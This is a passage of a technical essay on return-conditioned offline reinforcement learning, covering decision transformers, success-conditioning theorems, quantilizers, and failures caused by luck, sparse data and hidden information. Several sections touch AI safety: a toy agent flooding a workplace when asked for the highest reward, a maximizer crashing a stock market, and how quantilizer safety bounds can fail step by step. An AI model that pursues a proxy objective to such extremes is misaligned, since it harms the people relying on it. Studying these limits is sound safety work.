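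Success conditioning can't invent an action that the behaviour policy never took. Limiting the chi-squared distance from the old policy also restricts rare actions especially tightly. With a limit of 1, an action of probability 0.01 could rise to about 0.11. If the same limit applied instead to the KL divergence, another common measure of how much two distributions differ, the action could rise to about 0.36. This comparison is rough because the two limits are in different units. Russo proves a general version of this result, in which the gap widens as the action becomes rarer.

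But that result assumes a fixed limit, and success conditioning doesn't have one. The data set the limit, and they can set it very high. Take the three-action example again and count only a return of 10 as a success. The success rate of the behaviour policy is 0.01, and only action C, with probability 0.01, ever succeeds. The success-conditioned policy takes C every time. Its chi-squared distance from the behaviour policy is

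0.01 × (1 / 0.01 − 1)² + 0.99 × (0 − 1)² = 98.01 + 0.99 = 99

The action-influence is also 99, so this complete change of behaviour reaches the limit exactly. If the only successful action had a probability of one in ten thousand, the limit would be 9,999, and the policy would again switch entirely to that action.

This example also contradicts a remark by Brun and Sun that every action the initial policy takes keeps some probability. The remark holds only for actions with a Q-value above zero. In the example, a single update eliminates the behaviour that made up 99 per cent of the data.

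"Conservative" therefore describes the two-armed bandit better than it describes this case. The theorem guarantees that the policy moves a long way only if the move brings a large relative gain in success. A user might reasonably want that, since a method that stuck with A and B when only C works would be useless. In TRPO and PPO, by contrast, somebody decides in advance how much change is acceptable. Here an extreme request can bring an extreme change, and the only limit the theorem places on it is set by the behaviour policy's rarest successes.

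### What the theorem assumes

All of this describes exact conditioning, in which the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies of actions among successes. A real model learns from limited data and makes errors, and Russo gives one bound on their effect. In a deterministic environment, if a model's log loss on successful trajectories, summed over an episode, is 0.02 above the minimum, its success rate is within √(0.02 / 2) = 0.1 of the exact policy's. The guarantee can be weaker in a stochastic environment, because luck helped the successful trajectories reach some of their states, and a model that copies their actions won't always have the same luck.

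This bound uses the loss on successful trajectories only. The model that ignored the label 10 had an average loss of only 0.046 over the whole dataset, but its loss on the episodes with a return of 10 was 4.61. For a loss that large, the bound allows any success rate. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a model will reach a rare target, unless engineers measure the loss on the trajectories that reached that target.

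The theorem also assumes that the success label matches the true objective. Russo describes a way to satisfy this assumption with numerical returns, which is to rescale them to lie between 0 and 1 and label each trajectory a success at random, with probability equal to its rescaled return. The chance of success then equals the expected rescaled return, so the guarantee of improvement carries over. In the three-action example, dividing the returns by 10 gives success probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Conditioning on these labels gives the gentle policy, which chooses C with probability 0.07 and has an average return of 2.86.

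Requesting a return of 10 changes the label, so the guarantee covers only the chance of getting exactly 10. In this example, raising that chance also raises the average return, because the environment is deterministic and 10 is the best return available. Russo treats such requests as proxies for the real objective, and these proxies can speed up improvement or reverse it.

The theorem also applies to a label that doesn't match what people wanted. In the apprentice example, if the label counts only the one flood in ten thousand as a success, exact conditioning raises the success rate from 0.0001 to 1.

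## How much a target return demands

The sorcerer's apprentice flooded the workplace when asked for the highest return in the data, but would have kept the floor dry if asked for only four buckets' worth of reward. How extreme a model's behaviour becomes therefore depends on how the user sets the target.

Sam Marks, in *safety considerations for online generative modeling*, describes three ways to set the target return. The user can pick a fixed return that would be satisfactory, such as 100. Marks likens this to a *satisficer*, an agent that settles for a good enough result. The user can instead pick a percentile of the returns seen so far, such as the 95th. That makes the model a kind of *quantilizer*, an agent that samples from the best-scoring fraction q of a base distribution rather than taking the best option. Or the model can sample from all the recorded behaviour, favouring high returns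 by weighting each behaviour in proportion to the exponential of its return.

The three-action example shows how these rules differ. In the exponential rows, each action's weight is its behaviour probability times exp(return / β), so a smaller β favours high returns more strongly.

| Rule | A (return 1) | B (return 5) | C (return 10) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.45 |
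| Fixed target of 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Top 5 per cent | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Exponential, β = 2 | 0.365 | 0.270 | 0.365 | 5.37 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 9.62 |

A fixed target of 10 would give C every time, so asking for a "good enough" return doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. If recorded players almost never reached the score that would satisfy the user, conditioning on that score selects very unusual play. A percentile target avoids this because it is set relative to the returns in the data. But it has to mean "this return or better", because the 95th percentile in the example is 5, and conditioning on exactly 5 would give B every time.

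Marks is most hopeful about the percentile rule. He is more nervous about the exponential one, which "feels much more like an optimizer".

### Exponential targets and the KL penalty

That impression has a precise basis. Sampling with exponential weights gives the same policy as maximizing reward with a penalty for moving away from the base distribution, where the penalty is β times the KL divergence. For a base distribution p₀ over trajectories and a new distribution p, the KL divergence is

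KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(τ) log(p(τ) / p₀(τ))

where the sum runs over trajectories τ. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The penalized objective is

J(p) = Σ p(τ) R(τ) − β KL(p ‖ p₀)

where R(τ) is the return. Let p* be the exponentially weighted distribution, p*(τ) = p₀(τ) exp(R(τ) / β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

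R(τ) = β log(p*(τ) / p₀(τ)) + β log Z

Substituting this for R(τ) in the objective cancels the p₀ terms and leaves

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*)

Only the last term depends on p, and it is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only at p = p*.

A return-conditioned model can sample from p* without further training if it can also predict how likely each return is. It first draws a target return with probability proportional to P(R) exp(R / β), then samples a trajectory conditioned on that return. This produces p* because all trajectories with the same return have the same exponential weight.

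A model trained only by log loss can therefore act as an imitator, a maximizer, or anything in between, depending on how the user samples the target return. It imitates the data when β is very large, and as β shrinks towards zero, it concentrates all its probability on the highest return the base distribution can produce.

### Sampling a high return before acting

Setting targets by hand is awkward when one model has to play many games with different scores. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained a single model on recorded play from 41 Atari games and let it choose its own targets with exponential weights. They changed the order of the tokens so that the model predicts the return-to-go after seeing the screen and before choosing an action. At every step of play:

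1. The model gives a probability for each return-to-go from −20 to 100.
2. The program adds 10 × (R + 20) / 120 to the log-probability of each return R.
3. It draws a return from the adjusted distribution.
4. The model draws an action conditioned on that return.

Each extra point of return multiplies the weight by exp(10 / 120), or about 1.09, so β is 12 points. After this weighting, a return of 80 is more likely than a return of 20 unless its original probability under the model was more than about 148 times lower. Lee and colleagues call the resulting targets "high-but-plausible".

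Chen and colleagues had used a similar idea in a toy problem, finding the shortest path through a network of points. They trained a model only on random walks, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal. The model produced optimal paths when they made it generate the highest possible return at each point and then act on that return.

On a scale where 100 is human performance, the multi-game model averaged 126 over the middle half of its results, compared with 101 for the data. It beat plain imitation in 31 of the 41 games, but models trained on one game each still did best. Lee and colleagues trained the largest model only once because of the cost, but five runs of a smaller one varied little. They also report that the multi-game model beat the best recorded score in some of its games, though that comparison used only its three best games.

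### The quantilizer bound

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, announced a paper by Jessica Taylor in *New paper* (2015). Taylor's paper proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximizers. She worries about goals that leave out something their designers care about. Her example is a maximizer that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

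A quantilizer over trajectories ranks them by return, keeps the top fraction q of the probability and discards the rest. The probabilities of the trajectories it keeps must still sum to 1, so it divides each of them by q. For every trajectory,

new probability ≤ p₀(τ) / q

Summing over any set of trajectories gives the same limit for the set. With q = 0.05, no kind of behaviour can become more than 20 times as likely as it was in the data, even if nobody thought to list it as dangerous. The apprentices' flood has the highest reward, so it falls in the top fraction and reaches the limit exactly, rising from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500.

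The exponential rule has no such fixed limit. Suppose the three-action example also had an action D, with a probability of one in a million and a return of 30. With β = 1, its weight would be about ten million, compared with 236 for the other three actions together, so the model would nearly always choose D. The KL penalty for switching entirely to D is log 1,000,000 = 13.8, well below its return of 30. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 would choose D at most once in 50,000 tries. The KL penalty limits the average change in log-probability, whereas the quantilizer limits the change for every trajectory, which matters because accidents are usually rare trajectories.

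The bound depends on the base distribution. If one in twenty recorded trajectories is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 may select only disastrous ones.

Lee and colleagues also tried a rule close to quantilizing. They drew 128 returns from a slightly flattened version of the model's predictions and used the highest as the target, which worked about as well as the exponential weights. Taking the best of 128 draws can't make any return more than 128 times as likely as in a single draw. But that limit applies to one step, and the program repeats the draw at every step. A commenter on Marks's post raises this as a general problem with quantilizers, because a series of actions that each look human can add up to a plan that no human would follow. If each of ten actions can become 10 times as likely, the whole sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely.

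### Why chance weakens the bound

Conditioning on the whole trajectory, instead of quantilizing each step, avoids this compounding in a deterministic environment. The model multiplies the probability of each action by

P(top fraction | after the action) / P(top fraction | before the action)

In a deterministic environment, no randomness intervenes between one action and the next, so the numerator of each ratio equals the denominator of the following one. Multiplying the ratios for a trajectory cancels everything except the final probability, which is 1 for a trajectory in the top fraction, and the initial probability, which is q. The product is 1/q, as in the bound. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use the same cancellation to prove their guarantee for return conditioning.

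In a stochastic environment, chance affects what happens between actions, so the ratios no longer cancel. A quantilizer that could sample a whole trajectory would get favorable chance outcomes along with the actions, but a model acting in the environment can choose only its actions.

Suppose that a recorded gambler places a bet on one day in ten and otherwise goes home. The bet wins with probability 0.5, and a win ends the day. After a loss, the gambler bets again one time in ten, at the same odds, and then goes home whatever happens. If a win counts as a return of 1 and anything else as 0, the top fraction consists of the winning days, and

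q = 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.0525

The limit 1/q is therefore about 19. Every winning day began with a bet, and every win after a first loss came from a second bet, so a model conditioned on winning always bets, and bets again after a first loss. It loses twice on 25 per cent of days, compared with 0.25 per cent for the gambler. That is a 100-fold increase, well above the limit. Drawing a whole day from the winning records would never produce two losses.

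Another comment on Marks's post describes a related problem with the exponential rule. Applying the rule step by step makes an agent behave as if each action will lead to the best possible next state.

### Targets that the data barely support

A high target return is also harder to learn. If return coverage is 0.01, a dataset of 10,000 trajectories contains only about 100 examples of the target. Coverage depends on the state, so a return at a modest percentile of the whole dataset may be unreachable from a poor starting state.

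Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a bound for exact conditioning in a nearly deterministic environment. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step,

target return − expected return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

where α is the return coverage at the start, ε is the chance that a step departs from its usual result and H is the *horizon*, the number of steps in an episode. With ε = 0.0001 and H = 10, a coverage of 0.1 limits the shortfall to 0.12 points. A coverage of 0.0001 gives a limit of about 100 points, which is no guarantee at all when the most an episode can pay is 10. Their stochastic examples show that losses on this scale can really occur.

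Errors from limited data also grow as coverage falls. In a second bound, which assumes coverage at every state, the loss in return from imperfect training is proportional to 1/α and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples. At that rate, halving this loss would take 16 times as much data, though Brandfonbrener's group doesn't know whether the fourth root is the true rate.

Low coverage can be a serious problem even when only the recorded player's choices are random. In one of their examples, the player first chooses between two branches. The good branch gives 1 point for each step the player stays, and the recorded player stays with probability 0.1 each time. The poor branch gives half a point per step, and the recorded player stays with probability 0.5. The best policy is to enter the good branch and stay there.

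A request for 2 points favours the poor branch because most of the recorded 2-point games took it. Staying for four steps in the poor branch has probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, while staying for two steps in the good one has probability 0.1² = 0.01. Every other whole-number target below H/2 also favours the poor branch. Only a target above H/2 favours the good branch, because the poor branch can't reach it. The recorded player obtains such a return with probability at most 10^(−H/2), so finding even one example takes about 10^(H/2) games, or ten billion for a horizon of 20.

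A value-based method avoids this problem because it learns from individual moves instead of whole games. Once its data includes the results of staying and leaving in each branch, it can compute that staying in the good branch is best. In this example, about one game in twenty includes a rewarded step in the good branch.

Brandfonbrener's group found the same problem in a simulation of a point moving around a plane with a goal in the middle. The data came from a random walk that drifted towards the top right. When the reward rose smoothly near the goal, the return-conditioned models did well, though not as well as the best value-based method. They did poorly when only the goal gave a reward. In the hardest version, a ring around the goal subtracted 1 point per step, and a random walk that reached the goal usually lost more in the ring than it gained inside. The return-conditioned models didn't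 learn to obtain a positive return in this version.

The decision transformer can instead have the advantage when the data are scarce but good. On a pen-handling task with only 25 human demonstrations, it beat both value-based methods. The value-based methods recovered with 5,000 expert trajectories.

### Joining parts of different trajectories

In reinforcement learning, *trajectory stitching* means combining the good part of one trajectory with the good part of another. The charging robot did something similar when it skipped the bump against the wall, but only because its data contained a single action in the starting cell.

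Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return conditioning can't do this in general, even with unlimited data. Their example amounts to a map with two starting points, a village and a town. Walkers from the village reach a crossroads half the time and then always take a path with no reward. Walkers from the town pass through the same crossroads and always take the path to a reward of 1. A walker from the village who reached the crossroads could get the reward by copying what the town walkers do there.

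But no recorded walk from the village has a return of 1, so the data don't define what the model should do there with that target. A target of 0 is in the data, but it sends the model down the worthless path at the crossroads. The model could succeed half the time if someone set the target to 0 in the village and raised it to 1 at the crossroads. The usual procedure wouldn't do this, because it only subtracts rewards already received. A program that draws a new return at every step could make the switch, but it may still fail if the model's input also includes the earlier steps, because no recorded walk goes from the village to the good path.

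An experiment with the moving point supports this. When the recorded behaviour from the starting area led towards the useful trajectories, the small network that uses only the current state did nearly as well as value-based methods, while the decision transformer failed completely. Adding recorded trajectories that led elsewhere from the start made the small network fail too. Brandfonbrener's group concludes that the small network had succeeded earlier by falling back on the most common recorded behaviour when given an unfamiliar target.

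### Targets above the best recorded return

A percentile target always lies within the recorded returns, but a fixed target can lie above all of them. Users often choose such a target because they hope the model will outperform its data. The log loss doesn't constrain the model's behavior at that target, so the result depends on how the network generalizes. The model may extrapolate and do better than the data, the target may have no effect, or performance may collapse.

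Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that the performance of the small network from Emmons and colleagues' work can collapse at high target returns. On data from a walking robot with mostly low returns, the network's actual return rose with the target until the target reached about the highest return in the data, and then fell sharply. On two datasets with better trajectories, its performance did not collapse. Emmons's group had tuned the target for each task, so their scores didn't reveal the problem. Nguyen and colleagues always set the target to expert level, and on one running-robot dataset the network scored −0.4, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

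The decision transformer's performance held steady on all three walking datasets. Nguyen's group suspected that the model was ignoring unfamiliar targets, which it can do because the return is a separate token. To test this, they merged the return and the state into a single token. The modified model followed the target closely within the range of the data and deteriorated quickly above it, like the small network. A flat curve above that range may therefore mean only that the target has stopped affecting the model.

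More recent measurements suggest that the target return can have little effect even at ordinary values. For *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, which also proposes a remedy, Yang and Zhang (2026) ran several decision transformer variants 30 times at each of a range of targets. The gap between requested and actual returns was consistently large, and on the running robot the models hardly responded to the target.

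Evidence for extrapolation is weaker. Marks notes that the original decision transformer paper reports some tasks in which a target higher than any return in the data led to performance that was also higher, but he expects a ceiling in nearly all tasks unless the agent explores new strategies. Nguyen and colleagues report that an improved small network far exceeded the best recorded return in Qbert and Seaquest when given targets five times that return. It scored 19.1 and 1.4, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. Plain imitation, which has no target, scored 17.3 and 2.1, so high targets can't be the main reason for either result.

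A difference in units may explain the oddity. Lee and colleagues, who used the same collection of Atari recordings, say that its rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1. An event worth 25 points would then count as 1 in the data but as 25 in the final score, so a model could appear to beat the recorded best by a wide margin while playing no better than the recorded player.

Nguyen's group improved the small network with two changes to its training. They gave high-return trajectories more weight, and they sometimes raised the labels on the best 5 per cent of trajectories above the highest return in the data while keeping the recorded actions as the correct answers. The model thereby learns that an impossibly high target means "act as in the best trajectories". Some of the results with expert-level targets were:

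| Data | Small network | Revised small network | Decision transformer | Revised decision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| Running robot, mixed early training | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Average of nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

CQL still scored higher on average than either revised model on these datasets. A simpler fix is to cap every target at the highest recorded return, but Nguyen and colleagues found that no single cap worked best. On one walking dataset the original small network did better with a target of 0.8 times the recorded maximum, and on two others it did better with the maximum. Finding the right value means trying several in the real environment, which may be expensive or dangerous. Avoiding such trials is a major reason for learning from recorded data.

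## Luck mistaken for skill

A target return can mislead a model even when it is well within the range of the recorded data. In a stochastic environment, a high return usually comes partly from good actions and partly from good luck, and selecting trajectories by their return selects for both. The model can repeat the actions, but chance events occur at their usual rate whatever the target. Daniel Russo writes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that a policy that imitates successful trajectories "cannot re-create the luck".

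Luck affects the new behaviour through the factor P(target | s, a) in its formula. This probability includes every way of reaching the target, even a winning lottery ticket, and leaves out what the action earns when it misses the target.

### A gamble that sometimes matches a safe payment

Paster and colleagues give a small example in *You Can't Count on Luck*. Each episode is one choice among three actions, and the behaviour policy picks each a third of the time. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. One gamble gives 1 half the time and averages −6 the other half, so its average reward is −2.5. The other gamble also has a negative average reward and never gives exactly 1.

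Suppose that the data contain 300 episodes and that the user asks for a return of 1. About 100 episodes reached that return through the safe action and about 50 through a lucky gamble. The model therefore plays safe two thirds of the time and gambles one third of the time, for an average return of

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

A larger dataset wouldn't help. With 300 million episodes, the counts would be about 100 million and 50 million, so the model would learn the same two-to-one split more precisely. The lost gambles in the data are labeled with their losses, so the model learns from them only how to act when someone asks for a loss.

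The size of the loss doesn't affect the model's choice either. If a failed gamble lost 600 instead of 6, the model would still gamble a third of the time when asked for a return of 1, and its average return would be about −99. This doesn't contradict Russo's theorem, because conditioning raises the chance of getting exactly 1 from 0.5 to 0.83, and the theorem doesn't cover the returns in the other episodes.

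### Overconfidence

The *overconfidence* of a return-conditioned model is the gap between the target return and the average return it achieves with that target. In the gambling example it is 1 − (−0.17) = 1.17. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) calls a model with a large gap "inconsistent" with its input. In the paper's example, one action always returns 10, and another returns 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. When the target is 100, the highest return in the data, the model always chooses the second action. Its average return is 1, so its overconfidence is 99.

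Overconfidence is different from the reward lost by choosing badly. Choosing the long shot over the sure 10 loses 9 points on average, far less than the overconfidence of 99. The loss can be zero even when the model is overconfident. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe an environment with only one available action, which gives a reward of 1 with a small probability. If that probability is 0.01, a model with a target of 1 has an overconfidence of 0.99, although no policy could do better. This is still a problem for anyone who treats the target as a forecast.

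Besides luck, a gap can come from a target above anything in the data or from a network that doesn't use its target. More data or better training may shrink a gap caused by poor learning, but they can't remove one caused by luck, since even a perfect model has it.

### Two rounds of gambling

In longer episodes, the remaining target changes as rewards arrive, which can produce stranger behaviour. Suppose an episode has two rounds. In each, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a gamble gives 3 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. The gamble's average reward is 0.75, so the best policy takes the safe action twice, for a return of 2. The behaviour policy chose each action with probability 1/2 in both rounds, and its average return was 1.75.

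| Target | Share of recorded episodes | How those episodes reached it | Model's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | Safe twice | 2 |
| 3 | 9.4% | One win and one loss | 1.5 |
| 4 | 12.5% | One safe action and one win | 1.66 to 1.75 |
| 6 | 1.6% | Two wins | 1.5 to 1.69 |

With a target of 2, the model plays safe twice and always scores 2, because no other pair of actions returns exactly 2. With a target of 3, it gambles in the first round, since every recorded episode with that return consisted of two gambles. If it loses, the remaining target is still 3, which only another gamble can earn. If it wins, the remaining target is 0. The only recorded way to earn 0 in a single round was to lose a gamble, so the model gambles again, even though the safe action would add a guaranteed point. It therefore always gambles twice and averages 1.5, which is worse than plain imitation of the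 data.

With a target of 4, the model starts with either action half the time, because the safe action came first in half of the matching episodes. If it plays safe first, it gambles next and averages 1.75. If it gambles first and wins, the remaining target is 1, so it plays safe and gets 4 points. But if it loses, it still needs 4 points with one round left, and no recorded trajectory earned more than 3 in one round. This happens in three eighths of its episodes, although the original target was well within the data. What the model does then depends on how the network generalizes. Even if it always plays safe after losing, it averages only 1.75, the same as the behaviour policy.

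A user who knew that the best policy averages 2 could ask for 2, but finding that number is much of the original problem. A user who chose a target from the returns in the data might aim higher, because their maximum is 6 and their 95th percentile is 4. Asking for "4 or better" doesn't help, because the model then averages at most 1.74.

### When a model can reliably reach a goal

Paster and colleagues look for a general condition under which conditioning works. Their goal can be any property of a trajectory, such as its return or its final state. They call a goal *consistently achievable* if a model conditioned on it always meets it. Their theorem concerns exact conditioning on a goal that the recorded trajectories sometimes met, by a model that sees the whole history of the episode. It claims that the goal is consistently achievable if and only if, at every step,

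P(next state | history, action) = P(next state | history, action, goal met)

Learning that a trajectory met the goal must give no information about how its chance events turned out. A return of 1 in the gambling example fails this test. Half of all the gambles that could pay 1 won, but every such gamble in the trajectories with a return of 1 won. In a deterministic environment, every goal passes because the history and the action determine the next state.

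One half of the proof shows that the model always meets the goal if the condition holds. The probability that the model produces a given trajectory is the product of the model's action probabilities and the true probabilities of the chance events. The model copied its action probabilities from the trajectories that met the goal. Under the condition, the chance events also had their true probabilities among those trajectories. The product is therefore the probability of drawing the trajectory from the recorded successes, so the model produces only trajectories that meet the goal.

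The other half of the claim, that only such goals are achievable, seems too strong. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A recorded walker sees the weather before leaving and takes an umbrella on half of the rainy days. The walker stays dry on every sunny day and on half of the rainy ones, so two thirds of the dry days are sunny. Staying dry therefore carries information about the weather, which is a chance event. But a model conditioned on staying dry always meets the goal. It takes an umbrella whenever it rains, because the walker had one on every rainy day that he or she stayed dry.

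A weaker condition is enough, namely that after every chance event the model might face, at least one recorded continuation still met the goal. The umbrella example satisfies this condition, but the gamble violates it because no action after a loss can bring the return back up to the goal.

The theorem still suggests a fix, which is to condition on something that carries no information about luck. In the gambling example, engineers could label each episode with the average return of its action instead of the episode's own return. The safe action would then be labeled 1 and the bad gamble −2.5, so a request for 1 would always produce the safe action. Paster's group developed ESPER, a method that learns such labels.

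The model needs the whole history as input. An earlier draft wrongly assumed that the current state was enough, and Yang and colleagues found a counterexample. The current state can be insufficient because conditioning on a goal can link events that are otherwise independent. In the two-round game, for example, winning the first gamble doesn't affect the second, but in episodes with a return of 3, a win in the first round is always followed by a loss in the second.

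### A little randomness can cost a lot

According to Paster and colleagues, most standard tests for learning from recorded data hide the problem of luck. Atari games and simulated robots are deterministic or nearly so, so a sequence of actions that worked once will usually work again. However, an environment with very little randomness is not necessarily safe from the problem.

The bound by Brandfonbrener and colleagues limits overconfidence to ε(1/α + 2)H². It is loose when the return coverage α, the fraction of episodes that reached the target, is low, because selecting those episodes can concentrate flukes. If each of H steps departs from its usual result with probability at most ε, an episode contains an unusual result with probability at most εH. Flukes can therefore make up as much as εH/α of the episodes that reached the target. Imitating a fluke can lower the return by up to H when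 each step's reward is at most 1, which gives the bound's main term, εH²/α.

Two of their examples show the damage in an episode with a single choice. Both use a small probability ε, set to 0.01 here.

In one example, the first action always gives a reward of 0.99, and the second gives 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. The behaviour policy takes each action half the time. If the user asks for a return of 1, the model always takes the second action, because the first never gives 1. Its average return is 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the behaviour policy. Asking for 0.99 would fix this, since the model would then always take the first action.

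In the other example, no target return makes the model always take the good action. The good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.99, and the bad action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.01. Otherwise, each gives 0. The behaviour policy takes the good action 1 per cent of the time and the bad action 99 per cent of the time. The probability of taking the good action and getting 1 is therefore 0.01 × 0.99, and the probability of taking the bad action and getting 1 is 0.99 × 0.01. These are equal, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 takes each action half the time and averages 0.5, although always taking the good action would average 0.99. The only other return in the data is 0, and conditioning on that makes the model take the bad action almost every time.

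The bound is nearly exact here. A return of 1 has a coverage of 0.0198, so overconfidence can be at most 0.01 × (1/0.0198 + 2) = 0.525, and it is actually 0.5.

In the example where no target works, asking for a return of 1 raises the average return from about 0.02 to 0.5, which is still well below what the best policy earns. In the example with a guaranteed return of 0.99, asking for 1 doubles the chance of getting exactly 1, from 0.005 to 0.01, but makes the average return fifty times worse. Luck can therefore limit an improvement, or make the average return worse if the target leaves out most of what the actions earn.

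### Why a higher threshold helps and then hurts

Russo attributes losses of this second kind to a mismatch between the success label and the true objective. He studies *return thresholding*, which counts a trajectory as a success if its return exceeds a threshold. He compares this with *faithful* labels, the random success labels described earlier, where the probability of success equals the trajectory's rescaled return.

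At a given state, Russo measures the gain from conditioning by the average advantage of the new policy. He proves that

gain with threshold / gain with faithful labels = √(threshold influence / faithful influence) × alignment

Influence (the action-influence defined earlier) is high when some actions succeed much more often than others. Alignment is the correlation between an action's advantage under the threshold and its advantage under the true objective. A threshold does better than faithful labels if it separates the actions more sharply and still ranks them in roughly the right order. If alignment is negative, the new policy is worse than the old one.

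Russo illustrates this with a choice among 100 arms whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine moderate arms average 0.5, but their rewards are usually close to 0 or 1. One special arm averages 0.9, with most of its rewards near that value. The behaviour policy picks all arms equally often and so averages 0.504.

The moderate arms in Russo's version differ slightly in how extreme their rewards are. Making them identical allows an exact calculation. In the table below, each moderate arm follows a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which is in the middle of his range, and the special arm follows his Beta(18, 2).

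| What counts as success | Special arm's success rate | Moderate arm's success rate | New probability of special arm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful label | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.0% | 0.508 |
| Reward above 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 3.1% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.064 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

Raising the threshold to 0.85 helps because it excludes most rewards from the moderate arms but only a fifth of those from the special arm. The gain over the behaviour policy is about 2.7 times the gain with faithful labels. The whole increase comes from the influence term, since the alignment is still 1. At 0.99, the special arm rarely succeeds because its rewards cluster around 0.9. The moderate arms exceed 0.99 about four times as often, so the model moves away from the best arm. The alignment is now −1, and the average reward falls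 below the behaviour policy's. This reversal happens at a threshold of about 0.97.

In Russo's own version, too, moderate-to-high thresholds substantially outperform faithful labels and the highest ones do harm. His moderate arms differ from one another, so a very high threshold also favours the most volatile of them. The example is a calculation with exact probabilities, so it doesn't show where the crossover would fall for a trained network on a real task. Even the best threshold in the table gives an average reward far below the special arm's 0.9.

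Faithful labels would also avoid the loss in the two-round game. If the model's input is only the round number, conditioning on these labels raises the average return from 1.75 to about 1.77, whereas asking for a return of 3 lowers it to 1.5. Using faithful labels is safer but misses most of the possible gain.

### Conditioning also changes the assumed odds

Conditioning on a high return changes the apparent behaviour of the environment as well as that of the player. Every gamble in the trajectories with a return of 1 was successful. The model therefore copies actions from examples in which gambles never lose, even though they can lose when the model acts.

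Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, analyzes this effect in *control as inference*, which treats choosing actions as Bayesian inference. This approach adds an imaginary variable to each step that marks the step as "optimal" with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Conditioning on every step being optimal weights each trajectory by the exponential of its return. This is the exponential rule for targets with β = 1 and a starting policy that picks all actions equally often.

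In a deterministic environment, the resulting value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the next state. In a stochastic one it is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state, V(s′) is its value and E is the average over the possible next states. The exponential gives very good outcomes a large weight even if they are unlikely. Levine calls the result optimistic and says that it leads to risk-seeking behaviour.

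Consider one round of the game in which the safe action pays 1 and the gamble pays 3 with probability 1/4. The gamble's true average is 0.75, but its value by this formula is

log(0.25 × e³ + 0.75 × e⁰) = 1.75

Under this weighting, the gamble has a higher value than the safe action, so the model gambles 68 per cent of the time. The gamble wins in 87 per cent of the weighted trajectories, instead of 25 per cent. In Levine's interpretation, the method assumes that the agent can influence chance events in the environment as well as its own actions, but is penalized for moving those events away from their true probabilities. An agent with that power could take risky actions and remove the bad outcomes, but real agents don't have it.

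The correction is to hold the environment's probabilities at their true values and let only the policy change. The formula then becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

The gamble is now worth 0.75, and the probability of gambling falls to 44 per cent. It stays above zero because the objective also rewards varied actions. Yang and colleagues describe the same principle as maximizing over what the policy controls and averaging over what it doesn't. Levine's version requires estimating each action's value across its possible outcomes, but much of the appeal of return conditioning is that it avoids such estimates.

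### Hidden information and delusions

A similar error can occur even if nothing random happens after the action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, with the prize equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows which box has the prize always opens that one, and a model learns from recordings that don't show what the expert knew.

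The model opens each box half the time, as the expert did. But in every recording, the box the expert opened contained the prize. If the model treats its own choice like the expert's, it predicts the prize with certainty whichever box it opens. Ortega and colleagues call this a *delusion*. The expert's choice was evidence about the location of the prize because the expert knew the location, but the model's choice isn't evidence because the model doesn't know it.

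The correct calculation treats the model's action as an *intervention*, written do(action), which means that the action can affect later events but provides no evidence about earlier ones. For box 1, this gives

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

where the two terms stand for the prize being in box 1 and in box 2.

Return conditioning doesn't help in this game. If the prize pays 1 and the frog −1, every recorded return is 1, so the target of 1 has complete coverage. Each choice in the data also always led to the same result. The model still averages 0 when conditioned on a return of 1. Neither the theorem by Paster's group nor the bound by Brandfonbrener's group applies here, because both assume that the recorded player saw no more than the model does.

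Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to the target. In the recordings, a high return may be evidence about hidden facts, such as whether a card player held a good hand. Setting a high target gives no evidence about the cards, but a model that conditions on the target as if it were an observation will still play the way people play with good hands.

Delusions can also grow during an episode if the model's input includes its own earlier actions, as in a decision transformer. Ortega and colleagues simulated plain imitation of an expert choosing among five arms. The expert knew which arm was best and picked it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best arm gave a reward with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25.

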